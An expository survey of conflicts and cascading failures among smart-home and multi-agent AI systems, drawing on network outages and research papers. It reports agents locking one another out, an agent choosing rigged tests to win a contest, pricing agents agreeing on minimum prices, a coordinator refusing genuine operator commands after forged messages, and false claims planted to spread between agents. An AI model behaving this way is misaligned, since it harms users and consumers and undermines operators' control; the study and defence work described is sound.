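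Real users seem to run less risk than the published rules suggest. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 rules from 28 people. An updated version of the same method flagged about 57% of them. After considering what each rule was for, the researchers judged that only about 3% could realistically leak something harmful and 8.6% posed a serious risk of giving control to the wrong person. But they assessed the rules one at a time, so their result doesn't extend to chains of rules.

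Physical chains are the hardest to notice because the rules involved may not mention a common device. In *On the safety of IoT device physical interaction control* (2018), Ding and Hu used a program to identify, from apps' descriptions, which apps affected or monitored the same physical conditions. The program found 162 hidden chains among 185 official SmartThings apps, and Ding and Hu rated 37 of the chains highly risky. These too are possible chains, which could form if somebody installed the right apps in the right rooms.

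### Checking rules without running them

A computer can search written rules for conflicts before any occur, usually by model checking. The checker represents the home as a set of states, each a possible combination of device settings, and works out which events move the home from one state to another. It then searches the states the home can reach for any that break a stated requirement.

Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018), in *Soteria*, describe two safety apps that conflict. One opens a water valve to feed the sprinklers when it detects a fire. The other shuts off the water when its leak sensor gets wet. The sprinklers must run during a fire, but the researchers' checker found a sequence in which smoke causes the valve to open, the sensor gets wet, and the water shuts off while the house is still on fire. Among 65 SmartThings apps, the researchers found nine that each violated at least one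 of their 35 requirements alone. Combining apps produced eleven violations that no app had produced by itself.

The main difficulty is the number of states. A water sensor and a valve have four combined states, but thirty devices with two settings each have over a billion. A thermostat adds many more because it can be at any temperature, so Soteria has to group temperatures into a few ranges. Trimananda and colleagues built a checker that runs the apps' own code. It took 27 seconds on average to find a conflict over a shared device, and it caught 54 conflicts that the human readers had missed. On 800 of about 2,080 pairs, however, it ran out of memory or reached its one-hour limit before finding an answer. It could only warn of possible physical interactions, because it had no model of how heat or movement spreads through a house.

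*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) supplies that missing information as a map of which devices affect which conditions. Suppose one rule turns off a smart plug at night and another turns on a security camera when the family is away. If the camera gets its power from that plug, the first rule can stop the second from working, but this dependency isn't written in either rule. On a test set of 203 rules in 70 apartments, a language model given only the rules scored 0.59 at identifying conflicts, where 1 means finding every conflict with no false alarms. The same model scored 0.79 with the map and 0.95 with the map and some worked examples. The apartments had fewer than three rules each on average, so a home with thirty would be a much harder test. Somebody also has to update the map whenever the camera moves to another plug.

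### When the rule is a goal

An instruction such as "keep the bedroom free of damp" gives a checker much less information, because it doesn't specify which devices the agent will use or when. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration of HearthNet, a home system run by several agents. A user typed that they were working from home that day, and the agents dimmed the lights, lowered the speaker's volume and opened an app on a phone to turn off the television. The user hadn't specifically asked for any of these actions.

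A checker could still treat every tool an agent has as one it might use at any moment. This would catch every conflict that the agent's permissions allow, but it would also flag a conflict between the landlord's agent and the bedroom window merely because the agent can raise the thermostat. Using a list of the agent's past actions would be more selective, but the list goes out of date when the provider replaces the model.

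Goals have an advantage over rules, since an agent that understands why the window should open on hot days may keep it shut in January. But understanding doesn't help if two owners want incompatible things. On the same cold evening, the landlord wants the house warm and dry and the electricity supplier wants it to use less power. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which deals with power grids, notes that agents may also not fully disclose their objectives. The landlord's agent might see only that something keeps turning the heating down.

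### Three agents running a home

The team behind HearthNet had already seen agents lose track of one another in a home in daily use. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents, each using a different company's model. A Claude model on a desktop computer coordinated the other two. A Gemini model ran on a phone, and a GPT model on a small PC controlled the lights, switches, camera and sensors. The agents communicated through MQTT, a lightweight messaging system that many home devices already use.

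MQTT delivers messages but doesn't keep a common record of the work. An agent handed over a task by copying the full instructions into a message, and the recipient worked from that copy. Within minutes the copies differed, and nothing alerted the agents or their operators. One agent took part in an experiment through MQTT while its Telegram session had no information about it. The bathroom fan's app had a similar problem, but its record was a single yes or no that a programmer could compare with the fan. Two long sets of instructions are harder to compare, because they can mean the same thing in different words or differ in one word that matters.

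The other failure came from the researchers' security tests, in which they sent forged messages over MQTT, which accepted them. The coordinating agent then treated everything on that channel as a possible attack and refused genuine commands from its operator. It cooperated again only after the operator confirmed the commands through Telegram.

The agent had some reason to be suspicious, since it couldn't tell forged messages from real ones. But its suspicion means an outsider could stop a family from controlling its heating just by sending messages that look fake, without taking over any agent. Zhan and colleagues argue that ordinary software wouldn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use the content of messages to decide whether to trust a channel. They saw both failures in one home and did not measure how often either occurs, and other models might respond differently.

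### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in the testbed were supposed to cooperate, but Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions contradicted each other. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite one shared Python program in a different language. None of the agents initially knew about the others. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

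Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to interfere with their work. The models differed in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement, and dozens of runs were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In some runs, two of the agents gave up.

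To reach a truce, the agents had to work out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the truce came late, with one agent first winning by force and later giving back control. Anthropic concludes that being more capable doesn't reliably make a model better at handling such conflicts, and can let it take forceful action sooner.

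A truce may also leave the users no better off. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest that the best-performing language would win. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their instructions. This meets Anthropic's definition of a truce, although no human had agreed to the contest.

Three copies of one model may agree more easily than agents from a landlord, an electricity supplier and a heat pump maker would. The agents in the experiment also had far more control over their shared machine than most household agents have over a house. A household agent could still assume hostility, because repeated changes to its thermostat setting would give it the same kind of evidence that Anthropic's agents had.

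### Remedies and the failures they leave

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to rank the agents. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a design for smart homes, the safety agent always wins. A language model decides other disputes. If that fails, the system scores each agent on its past record and its rank, and as a last resort it uses rank alone. This would settle a conflict over the thermostat, but not the one between the sprinklers and the leak detector, since both are there for safety. Somebody would have to foresee that case and give fire priority. The system also acts only when agents send different commands to the same device, so it would not act on a conflict between the heater and the window, which are separate devices.

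Programmers often prevent conflicts with a lock, which gives one program exclusive use of something until it has finished. In a home this can be dangerous. Trimananda and colleagues describe an app that locks the front door when the owner leaves and keeps exclusive control of it until the owner returns. If a fire starts in the meantime, the fire app can't unlock the door for anyone still inside.

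HearthNet instead requires an agent to get permission from a coordinating agent before changing a device. Each permission covers only that device and a limited range of settings, and soon expires. It also becomes invalid if the shared record of the home changes after the coordinator issues it. In tests, HearthNet rejected all five out-of-date commands and all five expired or invalid permissions, with no false rejections. Zhan and colleagues tested only four agents and about ten devices, and assumed that agents might crash but would never be under an attacker's control. If the coordinator fails, no agent can get a new permission, even in an emergency.

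The team addresses the drifting copies with a shared record. A separate agent, which can't control any devices, keeps a dated history of tasks, commands and decisions, which the other agents check before acting. They can then discover that their information is out of date, but only about events that reached the record. Ding and colleagues note that common home sensors may report the temperature only every eight minutes to an hour, so the bedroom could pass 24°C well before the record showed it. Agents from other companies may not use the record. Zeng and Du observe that many homes now run several platforms, each with only partial information about the devices, which may issue conflicting commands.

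An agent can also misjudge what its owner asked for. In another HearthNet demonstration, a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights while the working-from-home arrangement was still active. The coordinator left the lights unchanged because it gave the user's explicit request priority over a schedule. But the user had said only that they were working from home, and the agents had chosen the brightness themselves.

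Asking the user would have avoided that mistake. Marghalani and colleagues require a person to approve every repair their system proposes, which is manageable when somebody is setting up a few rules but much less practical when the family is out and the window is about to open. People may also approve too readily. Most IFTTT users in the study by Cobb and colleagues were unconcerned about possible harms even after the researchers explained them. They were often right about their own rules, but a rule can affect people who never agreed to it, such as relatives and neighbours whose movements a camera or sensor records. In the rented house, the parents and the landlord might give opposite answers about the heating, and the agent would need to know whose answer counts.

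## Failures that spread from one agent to the next

In a cascade, one failure causes others, and those cause more. Suppose the heat pump's agent in the rented house stops responding one morning, and by lunchtime four other agents have stopped too. This could be a cascade. The landlord's agent may have kept requesting a reading from the heat pump until it clogged the house's network, which cut off the electricity supplier's agent and left the battery's agent waiting for a price. But the agents may instead have all relied on the same model provider, which went down, and that would not be a cascade.

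To tell a cascade from a provider outage, an investigator has to ask whether the later agents would have failed if the heat pump's agent had kept working. Disconnecting that agent early would have stopped a cascade but done nothing about an outage. The order of the failures is weak evidence, because agents that contact the provider at different times will discover its outage at different times.

The German inverters were a case of common cause, because they would all have responded to the same frequency. Many real collapses combine common cause with spread, in that every machine has the same flaw but needs a message from a neighbour to trigger it. Two old network failures worked this way, and engineers explained both in unusual detail.

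### ARPANET, October 1980

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, moved data between sites through small computers called IMPs. For several hours on 27 October 1980, almost no IMP could communicate reliably with any other. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) describes what the engineers found.

Each IMP regularly sent out an update about the state of its lines. IMPs that received it passed it to all their neighbours, so it normally crossed the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Each IMP numbered its updates from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. An IMP accepted and passed on an update only if its number was later than that of the last one from the same source.

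Because the numbers started again at 0, the IMPs needed a special rule to decide which of two updates was later. The update with the higher number counted as later if the gap between the numbers was 32 or less, and the update with the lower number counted as later if the gap was more than 32. Update 2 therefore counted as later than update 60.

Just before the outage, IMP 50 was malfunctioning and its neighbour, IMP 29, was losing bits from its memory. Three copies of one update from IMP 50 began to circulate, identical except for their numbers:

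- 44, or 101100 in binary
- 40, or 101000
- 8, or 001000

In binary, 40 is 44 with a single 1 changed to 0, and 8 is 40 with another 1 changed to 0, so Rosen concluded that a faulty machine had probably damaged the number twice while resending the update. By the rule, 44 was later than 40 (a gap of 4), 40 was later than 8 (a gap of 32), and 8 was later than 44 (a gap of 36). One of the other copies was always later than the one an IMP had last accepted, so the IMPs passed all three around endlessly.

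This work took up most of the IMPs' processing time and memory, leaving no room for the short messages that neighbours used to confirm that a line was working. The IMPs therefore marked their lines as down, even though nearly all of the machines were free of faults.

The engineers restarted several IMPs in their own building. Each one worked well until they reconnected it, when its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Restarting every IMP at the same time would have cleared the problem, but the engineers had no quick way to do that. Within an hour they had worked out another fix: making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. But most of the IMPs were unattended and the engineers could reach them only through the broken network, so a change that usually took minutes took several more hours.

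The designers had foreseen that updates might flood the network and had limited each IMP to a dozen new ones a minute. The limit made no difference because IMP 50 was off the network and producing no updates, while the other machines were forwarding three old ones. A quota on the messages each household agent sends would have the same gap if it didn't count forwarded ones.

### AT&T, January 1990

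AT&T's long-distance telephone network ran on 114 large computerised switches, and in mid-December 1989 the company installed new software in all of them. The software worked for a month, including the busy Christmas season. On the afternoon of 15 January the network began to collapse. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that about half of long-distance calls did not connect for much of that afternoon and night.

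*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces an account from the magazine *Telephony* in which Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the sequence of events. A piece of equipment at the New York switch developed a fault. The switch reset the equipment, which took four to six seconds, and signalled the other switches to send it no calls in the meantime. It then resumed handling calls.

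Under the old software, a recovered switch sent a message to announce its return. The new software saved time by treating the first call from New York as the announcement. A switch that received this call began updating its records to show that New York was back. If a second call arrived before it had finished, a programming mistake made the software fail, and the switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. It signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls, reset itself, and started sending calls of its own, which made its neighbours fail in the same way.

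Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, adds that the second message had to arrive within about ten milliseconds of the first. Each switch had a backup processor, but another closely spaced pair of messages shut that down too. Over nine hours, the network blocked more than 50 million calls.

The precaution against spreading the fault helped spread it, because the damage came when a switch returned to service and sent its calls in quick succession. A switch that stayed off would have done its neighbours little harm. AT&T ended the outage by reducing the number of messages between switches, so that fewer arrived close together. Agents that restart with a backlog of messages could cause similar trouble, especially if the agents they message have also just restarted.

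### When one failure can spread widely

At AT&T, two badly timed messages from one neighbour were enough to bring down a switch. Many components are sturdier and fail only when a sizeable share of the components they rely on have failed. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when a single failure can spread through a network of such components.

In the model, each agent fails once the share of its contacts that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 18%, an agent with five contacts fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but an agent with six contacts survives a single failure, because one in six is about 17%. While failures are still rare, hardly any agent has two failed contacts, so only agents with five contacts or fewer, which Watts calls vulnerable, can pass a failure on.

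Whether the failure grows depends on how many new links it can travel along at each step. Let z be the average number of contacts and p(k) the share of agents that have k of them. An agent with many contacts is at the end of many links, so the chance that a given link leads to an agent with k contacts is k × p(k) ÷ z. If that agent fails, the failure can continue along its other k − 1 links. Multiplying these and adding up over the vulnerable agents gives the condition for a wide cascade:

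sum of k(k − 1) p(k) ÷ z, for k up to 5, is greater than 1

If the links are placed at random, p(k) follows the Poisson distribution, and the sum simplifies to z × [p(0) + p(1) + p(2) + p(3)]. The two cases come out as follows:

- average of 4 contacts: 4 × 0.433 = 1.73
- average of 6 contacts: 6 × 0.151 = 0.91

When agents have an average of four contacts, each link that spreads the failure opens 1.73 more on average. One link therefore leads to roughly 240 after ten steps, and the failure can reach much of the network. With an average of six contacts, one link leads to only about 0.4 after ten steps, because the share of vulnerable agents falls from 79% to 45% and those that remain have few contacts to pass a failure to. The limit between these two outcomes is an average of about 5.8 contacts.

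The condition is exact only for infinitely large networks, and finite ones can fail unexpectedly. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts. In 1,000 trials, each starting from a small failure, nearly every failure died out quickly, but one spread to practically the whole network. An operator who tested such a network by deliberately causing a hundred small failures would have about a 90% chance of seeing none spread that far.

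Watts also found that varying the thresholds makes cascades possible in a wider range of networks. This complicates the advice to stagger the settings of identical devices, because if the devices also affect one another, the most sensitive ones can start a cascade that reaches the rest.

Several simplifications limit how well the model applies to a real agent population. It counts every contact equally, whereas a household agent may depend far more on the router than on the grocery service. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) extends the model to unequal links. In the model, failed agents never recover, so it couldn't reproduce the repeated restarts at AT&T. A failure also doesn't add work for the surviving agents. The random networks contain few small loops, while nearly all the agents in one house may be in contact with one another.

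The model's most important assumption is that an agent reacts to the *share* of its contacts that have failed. If one bad message is enough to make an agent fail, every agent is vulnerable however many contacts it has, the condition for a cascade becomes z greater than 1, and extra contacts make a cascade more likely instead of less. Before using the model, an operator would have to find out whether the agents compare their sources or act on each message as it arrives.

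### Failures that outlast their cause

The faulty equipment in New York was working again within seconds, but the telephone network stayed down for nine hours. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the problem has gone.

Retries are the usual reason an overload outlasts the fault that caused it. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second might normally receive 700. A client that gets no answer in time sends the request twice more before giving up. If a fault slows the service for a minute and every request times out, the 700 requests a second become 2,100. When the fault ends, the service can handle 1,000 a second again, but 2,100 are still arriving. It processes old requests whose senders have stopped waiting,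 so the new ones time out too and their senders retry.

Operators have to cut the original requests to about 333 a second to be sure of recovery, since three times 333 is just under 1,000. Below that load, a service will recover from any temporary fault without help. At 700 requests a second, it works normally until something disturbs it. Bronson and colleagues call this a vulnerable state, and operators choose it deliberately because leaving two-thirds of a service idle is expensive.

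In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The failures most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one lasted just over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable, and one disrupted home appliances and smart homes for several hours. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so the study can't show how many metastable failures end quickly. Some reports were also vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement.

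In over 55% of the cases, repairing the original fault wasn't enough, and engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. In 45% of cases there was more than one trigger. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. This requires knowing how clients behave when they get no answer. For ordinary software, an engineer can read the retry rule in the code, but a language-model agent may rephrase its request, try another tool or ask a second agent for help. Each of these could add load somewhere the simulation doesn't cover.

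### Errors that agents pass on

An agent that appears to be working can also do damage by giving another agent false information. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in groups of language-model agents and followed it from message to message. They built the groups with six popular toolkits, using three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent directs the others. In a mesh, every agent sends its messages to the whole group.

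The researchers put the false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as affected if it used or relied on the statement, but not if it rejected it. With five of the six toolkits, the error reached every agent. It spread step by step in the chains and within about three messages in the meshes. Some groups included an agent that reviewed the work, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

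In the star networks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began with the central agent reached 100% of the agents with both toolkits tested. One that began with an outlying agent reached 15.9% in one toolkit and 9.7% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it. A coordinating agent can therefore protect a group from its members' mistakes, but this arrangement has no safeguard against mistakes made by the coordinator itself.

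Xie and colleagues fitted these results with a model in which each affected contact gets a separate chance to persuade an agent. The fitted chance of recovery ranged from zero to 2.5% per round, depending on the arrangement. In this model, as at AT&T, more contacts mean more exposure, so Watts's finding that additional contacts can protect a network doesn't apply.

A second experiment suggests the opposite. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that had less support. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the individual false claims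 they followed from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected and 7% got worse.

It is unclear how much the chain improved the answers. The average scores for each model match the scores for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. The last answers may therefore have been better supported because of the model that wrote them, rather than because two others had gone before. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769. Some later answers had fewer unsupported claims because they had dropped claims altogether, including true ones. A single agent that could look up documents scored worse than the full chain on support, at 0.333, but better on accuracy, at 0.798.

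The two experiments probably differ mainly in whether an agent could detect the error. A model is trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis and can correct a mistake about it, but its training gives it no information about where a company keeps its data. Xie and colleagues had also put the false notice in an agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they instead inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final result, except with one combination of toolkit and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs.

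Household agents mostly exchange local information. If the damp agent reports that the bedroom is at 12°C, the heat pump's agent can't tell from its training whether this is true, so the damp agent's errors would probably spread more like the false notice than like a mistake about ancient Rome.

### What happens over a hundred steps

A common argument that long chains of agents are unreliable assumes that steps fail independently, that nobody corrects mistakes, and that every mistake ruins the result. Under these assumptions, if each step goes right 99% of the time, the chance that a hundred-step chain succeeds is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37.

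Now suppose a checker examines each step, catches 90% of the mistakes and has those steps redone. About one step in a thousand then contains an uncaught mistake, so the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 90% (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). But if the checker also rejects 5% of correct steps, then in a hundred steps it will raise about five false alarms and catch about one real mistake.

Later agents can also repair mistakes that earlier ones let through. Let a be the chance that a step turns correct work into incorrect work, and b the chance that a step turns incorrect work back. Over a long chain, the chance that the work is correct settles at:

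b ÷ (a + b)

With a at 1% and b at 10%, this is 91%, however long the chain gets. The result depends heavily on b. At 35%, the rate at which Jamshidi and colleagues saw false claims corrected, the work would be correct 97% of the time. At 2.5%, the highest recovery rate that Xie and colleagues fitted, that figure would be about 71%, and with no recovery it would eventually fall to zero. The rates come from different tasks, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they show why an operator should measure how often agents correct one another before connecting a hundred of them.

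The formula applies to work that can be redone. If one agent has already unlocked a door or run down the battery, a later agent that notices the mistake can only limit the consequences.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code that sits between an agent and a service and counts failed requests. After a set number of failures, it blocks further requests for a while, then lets one through as a test and allows requests again if the test succeeds. This removes the retries that sustain a metastable failure. In the earlier example, breakers in the clients could cut the 2,100 requests a second to a small number of tests.

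Reconnection needs the most care. The AT&T switches already blocked calls to a neighbour that was resetting, and the trouble began when the block ended. Reconnections, like retries, need a random delay, and a safer circuit breaker would also restore traffic gradually.

Rosen wanted something similar for the ARPANET. An automatic alarm would detect when one task was using too much of an IMP's processing time, and would put the machine into a simple state so that engineers could reload it. If all the IMPs had done this together, the engineers could have restarted the network much sooner. Rosen added that the plan assumed the alarm wouldn't go off by mistake, since a false alarm on every machine would shut down the network.

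An ordinary breaker also reacts only to missing answers and error messages, so a confident false answer counts as a success. Xie and colleagues built a filter to stop false statements. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It blocks claims that contradict the record and returns them to the sender for correction. If repeated corrections fail, it leaves the claim out and lets the rest of the work continue.

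They tested the filter against false claims that were stated plainly or disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. Its lightest setting kept the final result free of the false claim in 89% of runs, and its strictest in 94%. Asking agents to review their own messages did so in only 32%. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens (the units of text that models process) for each usable, uncontaminated result, compared with 12,700 for self-review, and took more than twice as long.

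When the researchers left detection running but turned off blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence, even though detection still used nearly five times as many tokens. In these tests, a monitor that could record a spreading error but not stop it would have done almost nothing to protect the result. Blocking too much also caused problems. A guard that judged whole messages instead of single claims kept 79% of runs clean, but only 11% produced a result that was both clean and usable.

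The filter's success depended partly on a knowledge base the researchers built for the tests. A family has no confirmed record of where everything is and what every device should be doing, so a household version would have to mark many more claims as uncertain.

### Isolation between groups

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. If an operator divides 1,000 agents into ten equal groups with no links between them, a failure that takes down an entire group leaves 900 agents working. But the groups also can't share resources or information. One group may run short of computing capacity while another has plenty, and agents in one group can't use a weather warning that reached only another group.

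Most operators would compromise by removing some of the links, but this can backfire. Under Watts's rule, if the network stays connected, cutting the average from six contacts to four turns a network where a single failure usually dies out into one where it can spread widely. Under the AT&T rule, where one failed neighbour is enough to cause a failure, every link removed helps. Completely separating groups limits the damage under both rules, although a cascade can still spread through one group.

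Isolation also has to target the source of the failure. Ten groups that use the same model provider are all exposed to its outages. The ARPANET engineers could block one source of updates without cutting off any machine, because each update carried the number of the IMP that had issued it. They still lost hours because their controls ran over the network they were trying to repair. A household has the same weakness if the only way to switch off its agents is through the home hub they have overloaded.

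### Checkers that share the same errors

The calculation for the hundred-step chain assumed a checker that misses 10% of mistakes. A checker built on the same model as the worker may miss many more, because whatever misled the worker can mislead it too. If it misses 60%, six mistakes per thousand steps get through, and the chance of a hundred correct steps falls from 90% to 55%. Testing the checker on random mistakes wouldn't reveal this, so the tests would have to use mistakes that the worker's model makes.

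AT&T's backup processors are the plainest example of the problem because they were healthy but failed under the same conditions as the machines they replaced. The evidence on language models is less direct. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, self-review left between 73% and 100% of runs clean when a false claim was stated plainly, but 19% or fewer when it was disguised. An agent that had accepted the disguised claim while writing usually accepted it again while reviewing.

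Having a different model revise an answer might work better than having a model revise its own. Jamshidi and colleagues found that a single model revising its own answer scored 0.371 for unsupported claims, compared with 0.272 for a chain of three models. However, the models ran in a fixed order, so it is hard to tell whether using different models caused the difference. The experiments with shared identifiers also found that models from different companies can make the same choices.

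Separate evidence may catch more errors than a separate model. If the bedroom sensor is stuck at 12°C, a second model that reads the same sensor will agree that the room is cold, while a cheap second thermometer would expose the fault. The ARPANET engineers protected their updates with checksums, numbers that reveal whether data has changed. But an IMP that had to resend an update rebuilt it from tables in its memory, and if that memory was damaged, the checksum couldn't reveal the damage.

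The IMPs had a separate hardware check that should have detected single lost bits. The engineers had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each alarm halted the machine until somebody went to restart it.

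## Coordination that nobody designed

Agents can also end up working together even if nobody designed or told them to. This emergent coordination may be harmless. If the agents in the rented house learned to take turns on the WiFi, the family would probably be pleased. But some protections, such as price competition, work only while participants act separately. With small agents, the risk depends partly on how much ability this coordination requires.

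### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The best-known evidence comes from programs far simpler than language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing programs that competed repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with a row for every situation it might face (here, the prices everyone charged last time) and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimated the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program adjusted the entry it had just used to reflect the profit it had made and the profit it could expect from the new situation. It usually chose the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tried another at random.

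The pricing programs couldn't send messages and had no instruction to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually raised them again. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) cites this result as proof that repeated interaction is enough to produce collusion.

An invented example shows why retaliation keeps prices up. Two sellers pay 10 for a product and charge whole-number prices. Their 100 customers all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. When both charge 15, each earns 50 × 5 = 250 a round. A seller that drops to 14 takes every customer and earns 100 × 4 = 400. If the other responds by dropping to 11, the first can earn at most 50 in the next round. Its total for the two rounds is at most 450, less than the 500 it would have earned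 if both had stayed at 15. A program that remembers only the last round's prices can learn this without any concept of an agreement.

The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries, unless its owner trained the program in a simulation first.

Language-model agents need much less practice. Anthropic placed three to eight of them in a pricing game, where each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt them all, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

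The agreed minimums are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. Identical sellers that compete fiercely also end up matching, but at a price close to cost. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know how far the price stayed above cost, or what happened when a seller cut it. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but gives no price levels for that version of the game. Another of its experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows that communication doesn't guarantee cooperation. Agents that could communicate all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

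A marketplace could ban private messages between sellers' agents. It can't hide their prices, though, because customers need to see them.

### The naming game

In the pricing game, every seller gains from a high price. The naming game removes that kind of shared preference by making all the options equally good. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with language models as follows:

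1. A computer picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent sees a list of possible names, which are single letters in random order, and a record of its own last five meetings.
3. Each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The agents add the result to their records, and the computer picks another pair.

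The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a population. Nothing rewarded the agents for agreeing as a group.

Most of the experiments used 24 agents and ten names. Early meetings usually failed, since two agents choosing at random among ten names match only one time in ten. Several names were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly became dominant. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of two versions of Llama 3 each agreed on a name by the fifteenth population round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from 26 names.

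The agents' behaviour from one meeting to the next explains much of this. In a version with only two names, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its first partner repeated the name 99.4% of the time, while one that had failed to match switched names 97.3% of the time. A name that happens to be slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it spreads further. A theoretical model that uses simple rules instead of a language model predicts much the same course.

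### Group preferences that no single agent has

Some names won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if the names are equally good. In the two-name version, this wasn't because individual agents preferred the winner. Over 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

The preference for M appeared by the third meeting. Agents that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. Agents that had failed by playing Q first and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. The two rates would have been equal if agents had treated the letters alike. Each later meeting magnified the difference, because agents encountered M more often in successful pairings.

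In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, much the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) later studied how this depends on group size. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, so that they could simulate large populations without running the model each time. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where there was none. For one pair of words, Llama agents individually favoured one option, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, yet in populations, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

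Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with five agents can therefore produce the opposite result from a deployment with fifty. However, someone who has measured a model's responses may be able to predict what a very large population will do. Each of these populations used a single model and had only two options, so mixed populations could behave differently.

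### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds to its convention. They started with every agent agreeing on one of two names, then introduced committed agents that always used the other name. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 of 24 agents, a majority).

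In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some of the spread among the models may come from the set-up, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five. The threshold also depended on the convention, with more committed agents needed to overturn the name that the population favoured. Llama 3.1 populations dropped the less favoured name without any committed agents.

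An operator therefore can't rely on a general safety margin such as 25%. They would have to measure the threshold for their own model and for each convention that matters, and again whenever the model changed.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arose spontaneously. The models' training data probably included some of the extensive published research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's instructions, ten times each, and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and gave repetition as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg add that agents which keep the last matching name are bound to match more often later, so the agreement is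 partly built into the rules.

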